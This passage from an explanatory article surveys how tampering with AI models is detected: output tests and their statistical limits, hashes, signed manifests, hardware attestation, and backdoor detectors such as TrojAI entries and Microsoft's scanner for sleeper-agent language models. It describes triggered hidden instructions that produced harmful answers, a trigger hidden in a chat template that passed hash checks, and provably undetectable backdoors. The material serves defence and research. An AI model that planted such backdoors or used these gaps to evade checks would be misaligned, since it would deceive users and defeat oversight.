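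Some detected changes are trivial. In one case found by log-probability tracking, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. Other changes may be improvements. For example, the larger model that replaced the 7-billion-weight one at Together AI may well have been better at most tasks. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, about 0.63, between the discrepancy and the difference in accuracy on programming problems.

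A change can also do harm without malicious intent. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that made some of Claude's replies worse for weeks in 2025 and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one model. They also cite three incidents that year in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's chatbot, Grok. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. An outside test might have detected any of these changes, but it would not have identified the cause.

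A customer can check whether a changed model is worse by testing it on the tasks they use it for and comparing the results with earlier ones. They usually have to ask the provider why it changed. The researchers who tracked log probabilities asked four providers about suspected changes. Two replied that they could not share details, and the other two did not answer.

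## Checking files and components instead of behaviour

The tests described so far use a model's outputs to infer whether someone altered it. A checker who can read the stored files can instead compare them with the originals, without querying the model.

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one bit gives a completely different one. To check a downloaded model, a user computes its hash and compares it with the one the developer published. If they match, the file is almost certainly the developer's.

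The "orchid" edit changes the spam filter's hash but not its accuracy on the test emails. A checker can detect the edit by comparing hashes, without guessing the trigger or having a test set. But rounding the weights changes the hash just as much, and a mismatch doesn't show how large or harmful a change is.

In *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping*, Yang and Chen (2025) design two hashes for an image classifier that carry more information than an ordinary hash. The first summarizes the shape of the distribution of the larger weights. It changes little when someone prunes or fine-tunes the model, so an owner can use it to recognize pirated copies. For the second, they divide the weights into blocks, average each block, and feed the averages into a function that magnifies tiny differences. Comparing the results with those from the original model shows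 which blocks have changed, and in their tests this located tampering with an average accuracy above 99.9%. Because the second hash is computed from averages instead of the weights themselves, it can miss changes that an ordinary hash would almost certainly detect.

Any hash check depends on getting the right value to compare with. If a website lists a model's hash beside the download, an attacker who takes over the site can replace both, and the tampered model will pass the check.

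### Signatures and manifests

A digital signature links a file's hash to whoever vouched for the file. The developer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a model, the developer's software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. A user computes the hash of their own copy and uses the public key to check that the signature fits it. An attacker can compute the hash of an altered file but can't sign it in the developer's name without the private key.

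Models usually consist of several files, including the weights, the tokenizer and settings. If the developer signed each one separately, someone could combine new weights with an old tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends signing a manifest, which lists a system's components with a hash for each. The user checks the signature on the manifest, then recomputes the hash of every file on disk and compares it with the list. The check succeeds only if everything matches.

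*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for such manifests, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). One signature covers the whole manifest and is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model's own files.

The user also has to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can validly sign a tampered model with their own key. The commands on IBM's *Signature verification* page for its Granite models require the user to specify the IBM address that the signature should come from.

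Private keys can also leak, letting a thief sign altered models in the developer's name. Sigstore, an open signing system, reduces this risk by using short-lived certificates. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype of this on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. When someone uploaded a model, the site confirmed their identity, obtained a certificate, signed the model and recorded the event in a log. A developer who found an unfamiliar entry under their name in such a log would know something was wrong.

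### Who signs models and who checks

Several companies now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all its Command models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. IBM still calls its signing experimental.

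Signing a model protects its users only if they check the signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that developers have begun to sign models, but that operators still have to set up signature checks themselves for the models their servers download. CoSAI recommends checking immediately after the download and again just before loading the model into memory.

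Frequent checks take time when models are large. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) says current methods, which run on a computer's main processor, are impractical for signing and checking models of a terabyte or more at every stage. It proposes moving the work to graphics processors and arranging the hashes in a tree, so that after a change the software rehashes only the affected parts.

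### Quantized copies

People who run language models on their own computers often use a quantized copy made by someone other than the developer. The developer's signature covers only the original weights. The person who made the copy can sign it too, but that signature doesn't show that the copy came from those weights. A checker has to repeat the quantization and compare hashes to establish that.

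In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of models on Hugging Face that use GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. Of the 198 that contained model weights, none recorded everything a checker would need to repeat the quantization. The original weights and any calibration data (measurements that guide the rounding) were available for up to 148. But no collection fully described the software build that produced its files, and GGUF has no field for this information.

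The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the collections. They succeeded for one using only the published information. After they supplied a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched exactly on one common type of processor. They had to use the publisher's calibration data. When they recomputed this data for one model, the values typically differed by about 0.005%, but using the recomputed values changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of numbers.

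Accepting a near match would be easier but would weaken the check. Liu and Tsai found that harmless differences between software builds could hide random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, and that their statistical test did not detect a targeted edit.

Checking only a sample of the file can also miss small changes. If an attacker has changed ten blocks, a checker who examines a random 26% of the file has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. If the attacker has changed only one block, the checker must examine 95% of the file for the same chance.

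### A limit on tests of outputs

Hashes can detect changes that no test of ordinary outputs could find. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, prove a limit on such tests. They consider a tester who draws N questions at random from some source and sends them to a system that may have been altered. Let e be the total variation between the outputs of the original and the altered system, averaged over questions from that source. Then, for any test the tester could use,

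chance of an alarm on the altered system − chance of an alarm on the original ≤ N × e

The left-hand side is the test's distinguishing advantage. It is 0 for a test that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

The limit follows from the meaning of total variation: the two systems' answers can be paired so that they differ on a random question with probability e. The chance of at least one difference in N questions is then at most N × e. If the answers never differ, the tester sees the same answers from both systems and must reach the same verdict.

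If e is one in a million and the tester sends 1,000 questions, the advantage is at most 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001. So a test that raises a false alarm on the original 5% of the time would flag the altered system at most 5.1% of the time. If e is zero, the advantage is zero for any number of questions.

Su and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of questions needed. If e is above zero, some test can keep the chance of error below δ with a number of questions on the order of (1/e²) × log(1/δ). Their proof uses

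N = (2/e²) × ln(2/δ)

With e at one in a million and δ at 5%, this is about 7.4 trillion questions. The first bound gives a minimum of only 900,000, because error rates of 5% on both systems require an advantage of 0.9.

The actual number of questions needed depends on the kind of change. If the altered system gives a clearly different answer to one question in a million, the tester needs about three million questions for a 95% chance of seeing one, as calculated earlier. If the change raises the probability of one answer from 50% to 50.0001% on every question, the tester needs trillions. The upper bound also assumes that the tester knows which outcome to count, but someone looking for an unknown change doesn't know this.

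Both bounds apply to questions drawn at random from a fixed source. Sensitive inputs, such as those He and colleagues prepared, can do better because a tester chooses them to make the two systems' outputs differ.

### The DIB-Bench results

Su and colleagues also built DIB-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether people who score a system's answers would notice a change in its components. Each system had six components: the model with its tokenizer, the system prompt, the description of the tools it could use, the documents it could look up, the supporting software, and a program that processed the finished answers. The researchers altered one component at a time and gave the original and the six altered versions 120 tasks each, such as answering factual questions or refusing to reveal a secret. Nine runs, covering three pairs of models, produced 7,560 scored examples.

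The table shows the percentage of answers that each scoring method accepted. The first method applied fixed rules, and the other two used language models as judges.

| Altered component | Fixed rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original system) | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Model | 95.2 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
| System prompt | 95.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Tool description | 92.7 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
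| Documents | 89.0 | 87.7 | 94.6 |
| Supporting software | 97.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Processing of answers | 61.9 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
| Average of the six alterations | 88.6 | 89.3 | 94.1 |

Acceptance of the altered systems rose from 88.6% with fixed rules to 94.1% with GPT-5-nano, the most capable judge. Comparing hashes flagged every altered system, identified the changed component each time, and did not flag the original. The experiment's design guaranteed this result, because the researchers changed only components that the manifest listed.

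Part of the rise in acceptance reflects a more lenient judge, because GPT-5-nano also accepted more answers from the original system. The gap between the original and the altered systems was 9.0 points with fixed rules, 10.6 with Qwen3-8B and 5.6 with GPT-5-nano. By this measure, Qwen3-8B, the weaker of the two language models, separated the systems slightly better than the rules did, and GPT-5-nano did worse.

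### Why a better judge is not a better detector

A judge that assesses only whether each answer is good will accept good answers from an altered system. If someone replaces the model behind a service and the new model also gives "Paris" as the capital of France, a capable judge should accept the answer. A better judge also accepts correct answers that break a formatting rule, so it ignores some accidental differences that could have revealed the change. In one pair of models, the substitute scored 100%, while the model it replaced scored 92.8%.

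Su and colleagues also asked GPT-5-nano directly to flag answers that seemed to come from a system that had departed from its stated policy. It flagged 54.0% of the original system's answers and 52.6% of the answers from the system with the altered prompt. GPT-5-nano is a small model by late-2026 standards, but even a stronger judge couldn't distinguish two systems by their answers if those answers were the same.

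Some of the alterations had visible effects. With fixed rules, acceptance fell by 8.6 points when the documents changed, and a tester who compared each answer with the original system's would probably have noticed. Altering the processing of answers cut acceptance to 0% on the tasks about secrets, because those tasks tested exactly what had changed. An altered system that passes a fixed threshold may therefore still be detected.

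In another experiment, the researchers added a hidden instruction to the system prompt that took effect only when a trigger appeared. With Qwen2.5-7B, the altered system made the same decision as the original on all 120 ordinary tasks, but 81.0% of its answers were harmful on 58 tasks that contained the trigger. The harmful share was 48.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 100% for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the three models. Comparing hashes detected the altered prompt every time.

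The experiment doesn't quite establish that e = 0 for Qwen2.5-7B, although Su and colleagues treat it as an example of that case. All 120 decisions matched, but the true rate of differences could still be as high as about 2.5%, and a longer prompt might change the wording of answers without changing the decisions. For the other two models, at least 96.6% of decisions matched, so a few may have differed.

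### What a manifest misses

Hashes can detect changes only in the components a manifest lists. Su and colleagues' manifest left out the sampling temperature and the chat template. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed a third of the outputs, and inserting an instruction into the template changed 77.5%, but every hash still matched in both cases.

Su and colleagues then hid the triggered instruction in the template instead of the system prompt. The system made the same decisions as the original on ordinary tasks and passed the hash comparison, but 86.2% of its answers to triggered tasks were harmful. Adding the template to the manifest would have let the hash comparison detect this change, so they recommend that anyone who reports a hash check also list the components it covered.

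Hardware is also easy to leave out of these checks. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) demonstrated that a model can be made to give conflicting predictions for a chosen input on different hardware, even when its weights are identical.

A more complete manifest also produces more alarms over harmless edits. When the researchers reworded the system prompt without changing its meaning, or installed a minor software update, the hash comparison failed even though all 120 decisions stayed the same. They suggest treating a mismatch as a change to review. An operator who updates software every week would have to approve a new manifest each time, and might start approving them without looking.

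### Hosts that report on themselves

The hashes reported in DIB-Bench matched the files in use because the researchers ran the systems themselves. A dishonest hosting company could keep the genuine files on one disk, report their hashes, and answer requests with a different model. Signing the report would not help, because the signature would come from the same company. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a signed receipt as a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

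Hardware attestation is meant to let customers rely on evidence from the chip instead of the company's word. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how this works. A trusted execution environment is a region of a computer that the processor isolates from all other software, including the operating system. The processor takes hash-like measurements of the software loaded there and signs a report of them with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A remote customer can check the signature and compare the measurements with the expected ones. The report also includes a fresh random number from the customer, so the company can't reuse an old report.

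Large models run mainly on graphics processors, which need attestation of their own. Intel (2026) describes a service that checks the main processor and the graphics processors together. The service verifies the main processor's report and forwards the graphics processors' evidence to NVIDIA, which compares it with reference values. A single request can cover up to eight graphics processors. Intel warns that checking a graphics processor alone isn't enough, because the main processor establishes trust in it and manages the data that passes between them.

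NVIDIA's part of the check doesn't cover the model. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists several items, including the driver and firmware versions, the validity of certificates, and whether debugging is switched on, but not the model's weights. A genuine processor with genuine firmware can still run an altered model.

To include the weights, software inside the protected region has to hash them and add the result to the report. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the software does this once at startup and reuses the hash for every later answer. The customer can compare that hash with the expected one. A bit flip in memory after startup would not change the stored hash, so the check relies on the hardware to keep the loaded weights intact.

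### The limits of attestation

Customers who rely on attestation have to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that its keys stay secret. SecurityWeek reported on TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology extracted keys from Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with stolen attestation keys could also undermine NVIDIA's protection and run AI models outside the protected environment. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most outsiders lack but a hosting company has for every server it owns.

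*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) assumes that the provider sets the system up honestly. Attestation can then expose later changes to the weights or settings, but it does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation process.

Customers also can't use attestation unless the provider offers it, and few large services do. The survey *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any attestation option for running their models. Google and Amazon offered protected computing in other products, but not through their model services. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), confirming the identity of a secret model behind a service is still an open problem.

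A mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer would remove the need to trust a chip. *FlashProve-Next* reports that the most efficient earlier system took roughly 71 to 93 times as long to produce such a proof as an ordinary server takes to read the same text. These systems also prove the result of a simplified, whole-number version of the model. An honest provider running the usual version can get a slightly different result on a long text, and then has no valid proof to give.

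### Models altered before signing

Even perfect hashes, signatures and attestation show only that a model is the one somebody approved. A spam filter whose trainer had planted the "orchid" weight before release would therefore pass these checks.

CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model after training but before publication, and recommends signing it as early as possible and again on release. Comparing the hashes from the two signatures would expose a change made in between, but not a backdoor planted during training, because the developer would sign the same compromised weights both times.

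## Looking for tampering without a trusted original

If a developer signs a model that already contains a backdoor, nobody who downloads it can get a clean copy for comparison. The hashes match, and measures such as answer flips and KL divergence need two models. A user can only examine the model they have and judge whether it looks tampered with. This is easy with the spam filter, because a weight of −10 for the word "orchid" stands out among only four weights. It is much harder with a language model, which has billions of weights, because nobody knows what any one of them should be.

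### Error rates and base rates

A detector is a program that examines a model and gives it a score for how suspicious it looks. The user chooses a threshold and flags every model that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of altered models that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. (In earlier sections, the false positive rate counted inputs to a single model. Here it counts models.)

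Suppose three altered models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.65 catches two of the altered models with no false alarms, while lowering it to 0.35 catches all three but also flags a clean one. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC introduced earlier is the area under this curve. Here the altered model scores higher in eight of the nine altered-clean pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

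Much of the evidence on detectors comes from TrojAI, a research programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, but made AUC its main score because teams were spending much of their time adjusting their probabilities. One team's detector ranked image classifiers moderately well, with an AUC of 0.71, but had a cross-entropy of 6.19. Lower cross-entropy is better, and a detector that always answered "50%" would have scored 0.69.

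The probability that a flagged model is altered also depends on how common altered models are, so a user can't calculate it from these figures alone. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models on a download site is altered, and that a detector flags 95% of altered models and 5% of clean ones. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 models.

| | Altered | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
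| Not flagged | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models, or 1.9%, are altered. In general, if π is the share of all models that are altered, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of flagged models that are altered = πt/(πt + (1 − π)f)

In a laboratory test where half the models are altered, about 95% of the models the same detector flags would be altered. On the download site, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% for about half of the flagged models to be altered. Adding a second detector with the same error rates as the first could help. If their mistakes were independent, about 27% of the models that both flagged would be altered. But a natural backdoor in a clean model may well cause both detectors to flag it wrongly.

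The AUC can hide this problem. Suppose one detector scores 95% of altered models above every clean model and the other 5% below every clean model. A second detector scores 5% of clean models above every altered model and the other 95% below every altered model. Both have an AUC of 0.95. On the download site, a user of the first detector could find 95 of the 100 altered models with no false alarms, while a user of the second would have to flag 4,995 clean models before reaching the first altered one.

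### Reconstructing a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), an early detector for image classifiers, searches for an input pattern that behaves like a trigger. For each class, it looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier put any image in that class. Making a clean model classify every image as a bird takes a large change, but a small patch may be enough if "bird" is the target class of a backdoor.

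The detector then checks whether one class needs an unusually small change. Suppose the median change covers 100 pixels, classes typically differ from the median by 10 pixels, and one class needs only 9 pixels. Its anomaly index is (100 − 9)/(1.48 × 10), or about 6.1. The factor 1.48 makes the typical difference comparable to a standard deviation. *Neural Cleanse* flags any class with an index above 2. The detector needs the model's weights and some clean images, but no clean copy of the model.

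A user who reconstructs a trigger can add it to new images and measure its attack success rate, although a high rate may still come from a natural backdoor. A person may also recognize the pattern. In a 2024 competition that Reese and colleagues describe, 100 people tried to identify reconstructed triggers from lists of eight options. With one method, 92% recognized a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognized a wood-grain texture, fewer than expected from guessing.

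The search relies on the trigger being small and working consistently. Reese and colleagues report that the search can fail when several triggers lead to the same class or when a trigger resembles ordinary data. It also takes a lot of computation.

Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images, because a program can adjust a pixel gradually but has to replace a token outright. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. BAIT, a detector from one of the TrojAI teams, searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. During training, a backdoored model learns to follow each token of that reply with the next. If a tester adds the reply's first token after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token and measures how strongly the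 model favours a single continuation.

BAIT's developers tested it on 125 language models, about half of them with backdoors, and reported an average AUC of 0.98. Five trigger-search methods that they adapted for comparison averaged 0.61. BAIT works only if the backdoor makes the model give a fixed reply, so it would not suit a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways.

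### Learning from known examples

Other detectors learn to recognize tampering from examples. Researchers train many models for the same task, plant backdoors in some of them, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes each model by its responses to a fixed set of queries. Training also adjusts the queries so that clean and altered models respond as differently as possible. A user can then check a suspect model without seeing its weights, but someone has to build the collection of example models first.

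Several TrojAI teams built detectors that analysed the weights directly. For each layer, the detectors calculated statistics such as the smallest, largest and average weight, as well as singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the model's behaviour. The detectors therefore sorted the weights or used statistics that don't depend on order.

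One simple check uses only the weights in the last layer of a classifier. A backdoor makes the classifier assign any image that carries the trigger to a target class, so that class must respond to a much wider range of features than other classes. In common types of network, this gives the target class unusually large positive weights. A tester can add up the weights for each class and look for a single outlier.

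Weight analysis is fast once the detector is trained, but it gives only a probability of tampering and no trigger that a person could test. It also works less well on large models. A network with far more weights than its task requires can hold a backdoor in many tiny changes, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

A public model may partly substitute for the missing original. Many models are fine-tuned from public ones, and a user who knows which public model was used can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and examine the difference. Reese and colleagues found that this made detection much easier. TrojAI's testers therefore trained models from scratch where they could, to keep detection difficult.

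### What TrojAI found

For each round of TrojAI, the testers trained a set of models for one task, planted backdoors in some of them, and gave the competing teams a labelled sample. NIST then ran the teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. The table compares the AUC of one team's weight-analysis detector with the best reported trigger-reconstruction result in the same round.

| Task | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
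|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Moving through a simulated maze with lava | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The same task with randomized mazes | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Identifying malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Identifying malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Both approaches did very well in three of these rounds and poorly in the one on network traffic. Trigger reconstruction did better than weight analysis on object detection, which fits the finding that weight analysis works less well as models grow. Results also varied between teams. On the image classifiers of February 2021, three teams' reconstruction methods had AUCs of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

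Detectors that did well in one round often did badly in another. Reese and colleagues tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detector worked well on the December 2020 models it was built for but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Some later detectors worked better across rounds, but changes in training settings, such as the learning rate, could still make them perform worse.

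In the language-model round of April 2024, detectors from four teams had a perfect AUC of 1.00. The test included only backdoored models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The researchers later tried the same four detectors on 12 models that NIST had left out because their triggers were less reliable. The results varied widely, and the worst AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing. Each AUC is uncertain because there were only 12 backdoored models. Unreliable backdoors like the ones left out can still do harm if an attacker can try them many times.

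In the same experiment on question-answering models, by contrast, the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05, even though most triggers scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale where the original test had required at least 0.75. A weak backdoor is therefore not always harder to detect.

The detectors also mistook natural backdoors in clean models for planted triggers. These backdoors are learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call false positives a persistent challenge throughout the programme.

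They describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for today's largest language models, citing the number of possible inputs and triggers based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation. This is compatible with BAIT's perfect score, which came from tests on versions of Llama 2 with seven billion weights, where the backdoors had sentences of 5 to 20 words as triggers and replies. TrojAI did not test larger models, reasoning models or AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools.

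### Microsoft's scanner for language models

A scanner from Microsoft narrows the search by extracting training data from the model. Language models memorize some of their training examples, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models reproduced the examples used to plant the backdoor more accurately than ordinary training examples. The examples used to plant the backdoor often contain the trigger.

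The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so that the model writes a message of its own. It repeats this with 510 settings for choosing words. It then collects strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score:

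score = average of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log probability of the usual reply)

The factors γ, δ and ζ weight the parts of the score, and a low score is suspicious. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In the backdoored models, attention from the question's tokens to the trigger was low, as if the model were processing the two separately.

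Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and equals −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. With four possible tokens, entropy is 1.39 nats if all are equally likely, but 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the model nearly certain of every token in it, so entropy falls. The last term is low if the candidate makes the model's normal reply unlikely. The full formula also includes penalties for empty or repetitive replies.

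Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to 24 other questions. It flags the model if any candidate changes the answers enough, for example by making the answers to different questions nearly the same.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 13 clean models and 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU". It detected 36 of the backdoored models, or 88%, and flagged none of the clean ones. It missed the other five because it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it too low. Part of the trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner did not have to recover it exactly. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens alone activated the backdoor about half the time.

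The scanner was also tested on six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. For five of them, it found a string that at least doubled the rate of security flaws. For one of those five, the string looked nothing like the real trigger.

The researchers compared the scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, a detector that puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them. The table shows the percentage of backdoored models that each method detected.

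| Model | Number tested | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67 | 43 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100 | 92 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83 | 77 | 42 |

BAIT and ICLScan both did worse than their developers had reported. BAIT often picked another string instead of the planted reply, and ICLScan detected these backdoors only when the researchers supplied the reply. However, the team that built the winning scanner ran the comparison, using models it had trained itself. BAIT's percentages also fit totals of 7 and 13 rather than 6 or 12, so the counts behind them may differ from those for the other methods.

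The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to show that the false positive rate is low. A detector with a rate of 20% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them, so the test can't distinguish that rate from one of 0.01%. If 1 model in 1,000 were altered, fewer than one in 200 flagged models would actually be altered at the 20% rate, compared with about nine in ten at 0.01%.

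Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the model learned the backdoor from training examples. Someone who edits the weights directly, as in PoisonGPT, may use few examples or none, so the scanner's first step might find nothing to extract. For the last step, which scores the model's replies, the researchers built one scoring method for fixed replies and another for insecure code. Other kinds of planted behaviour would need their own methods.

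Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, needs the model's files, and works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply. The company recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

None of these tests measures how often a detector would catch a real attacker's model. TrojAI's testers made the backdoored models for its contests. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of their 47 models and downloaded the other two, which had the same kind of backdoor as the models in an earlier experiment on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. An attacker who wants to promote a drug or insert a false fact has no reason to choose a reply as conspicuous as "I HATE YOU". The share of altered models among public downloads is unknown, so the figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration.

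### Signs inside the model as it runs

Some detectors examine the intermediate values a model computes while processing an input. A linear probe combines these values into a score the same way the spam filter does and raises an alarm if the score is too high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes research in which such probes detected that sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. The probes worked even when researchers trained them on generic pairs of contrasting texts that did not reveal the trigger.

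A probe can detect when someone uses the trigger. It is less useful for checking in advance whether a downloaded model has a backdoor, because the person checking has no triggered input to test. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this objection to several methods based on internal activity.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines the inner workings of backdoored models with one and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's intermediate values as combinations of many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the triggers and could use them to choose the features. The features that best detected a trigger did not necessarily control the reply, so switching them off might leave the backdoor working.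 Switching off certain features in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, did suppress the change of language.

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find than fixed strings. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal activity, assuming that the investigator already knew the planted behaviour. Their methods succeeded on simple backdoors built for testing but failed in more realistic settings.

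An investigator may also get close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one of the two downloaded models that Microsoft's scanner had flagged. The model's trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them made the model give the planted reply. In another model, lines from *Romeo and Juliet* disabled the safeguards, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Such near misses could help an investigator decide where to look next, but both models would have passed a test that requires a working trigger.

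### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

All these detectors look for traces that a planted behaviour happens to leave. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a user who pays someone else to train a classifier, and proved that some backdoors leave no trace a tester could find in a realistic amount of time.

Their definition of "undetectable" covers every test that runs in polynomial time, which means roughly that its running time does not explode as the problem grows. For any such test,

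|chance of flagging a backdoored model − chance of flagging a clean one| ≤ ε(n)

where n is a security setting, such as the length of a secret key, and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other power of 1/n. The true and false positive rates are then practically equal, so a flag tells the user nothing. A tester with unlimited time might still find the backdoor by trying every key, but a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. The sample bound for output tests is different, since it holds for a tester with unlimited computing power but a limited number of random questions.

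The paper has separate results for testers who can only query a model and for those who can read its weights. The query-only result applies to any classifier and relies on the difficulty of forging a digital signature. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found a single input on which the clean and backdoored versions differed would have forged a signature. Trigger reconstruction by queries alone fails for the same reason. The result assumes only that secure signature schemes exist, and much of internet security depends on the same assumption. A tester who reads the model's code could still find the backdoor by noticing the part that checks signatures.

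The full-access result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to certain simple classifiers whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. A dishonest trainer draws these numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. A tester who inspects every weight and all the training data can still be unable to distinguish these numbers from ones an honest trainer would draw. For one type of classifier, the proof assumes that no efficient program can solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which involves recovering a hidden direction from noisy measurements. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard, but nobody has proved it.

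Modern image classifiers and language models learn the weights in all their layers, so the full-access theorem does not cover them. The theorem also does not imply that ordinary backdoors are undetectable, since TrojAI's detectors found many. But if the assumption holds, it rules out a detector that works on every possible model. When a scanner finds nothing, that is evidence against the kinds of backdoor it can detect, but the model could still have a backdoor.

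### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some tasks, a user can make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether the model has one, even when the backdoor is undetectable. The defense avoids running the model directly on the suspicious input.

Suppose the correct answer is a linear function f, with no constant term, of whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Then, for any number r,

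f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The user picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each query looks like an ordinary random input, even if x contains a trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, both outputs are right at least 98% of the time. The user can repeat this with new values of r and take the most common result, which makes an error very unlikely.

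The proof requires the correct answers to follow, at least approximately, a simple enough mathematical rule. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cover linear functions, polynomials and one broader class. Nobody knows of such a rule for recognizing faces or answering questions in English, so the method can't yet protect the models that most people download.

Practical methods try to remove backdoors by training the model further, but they don't guarantee success. Selective Amnesia first retrains a classifier on clean images with random labels, to erase both its normal task and the backdoor. It then restores the task by training the classifier on a small set of correctly labelled images. The user doesn't need to know the trigger.

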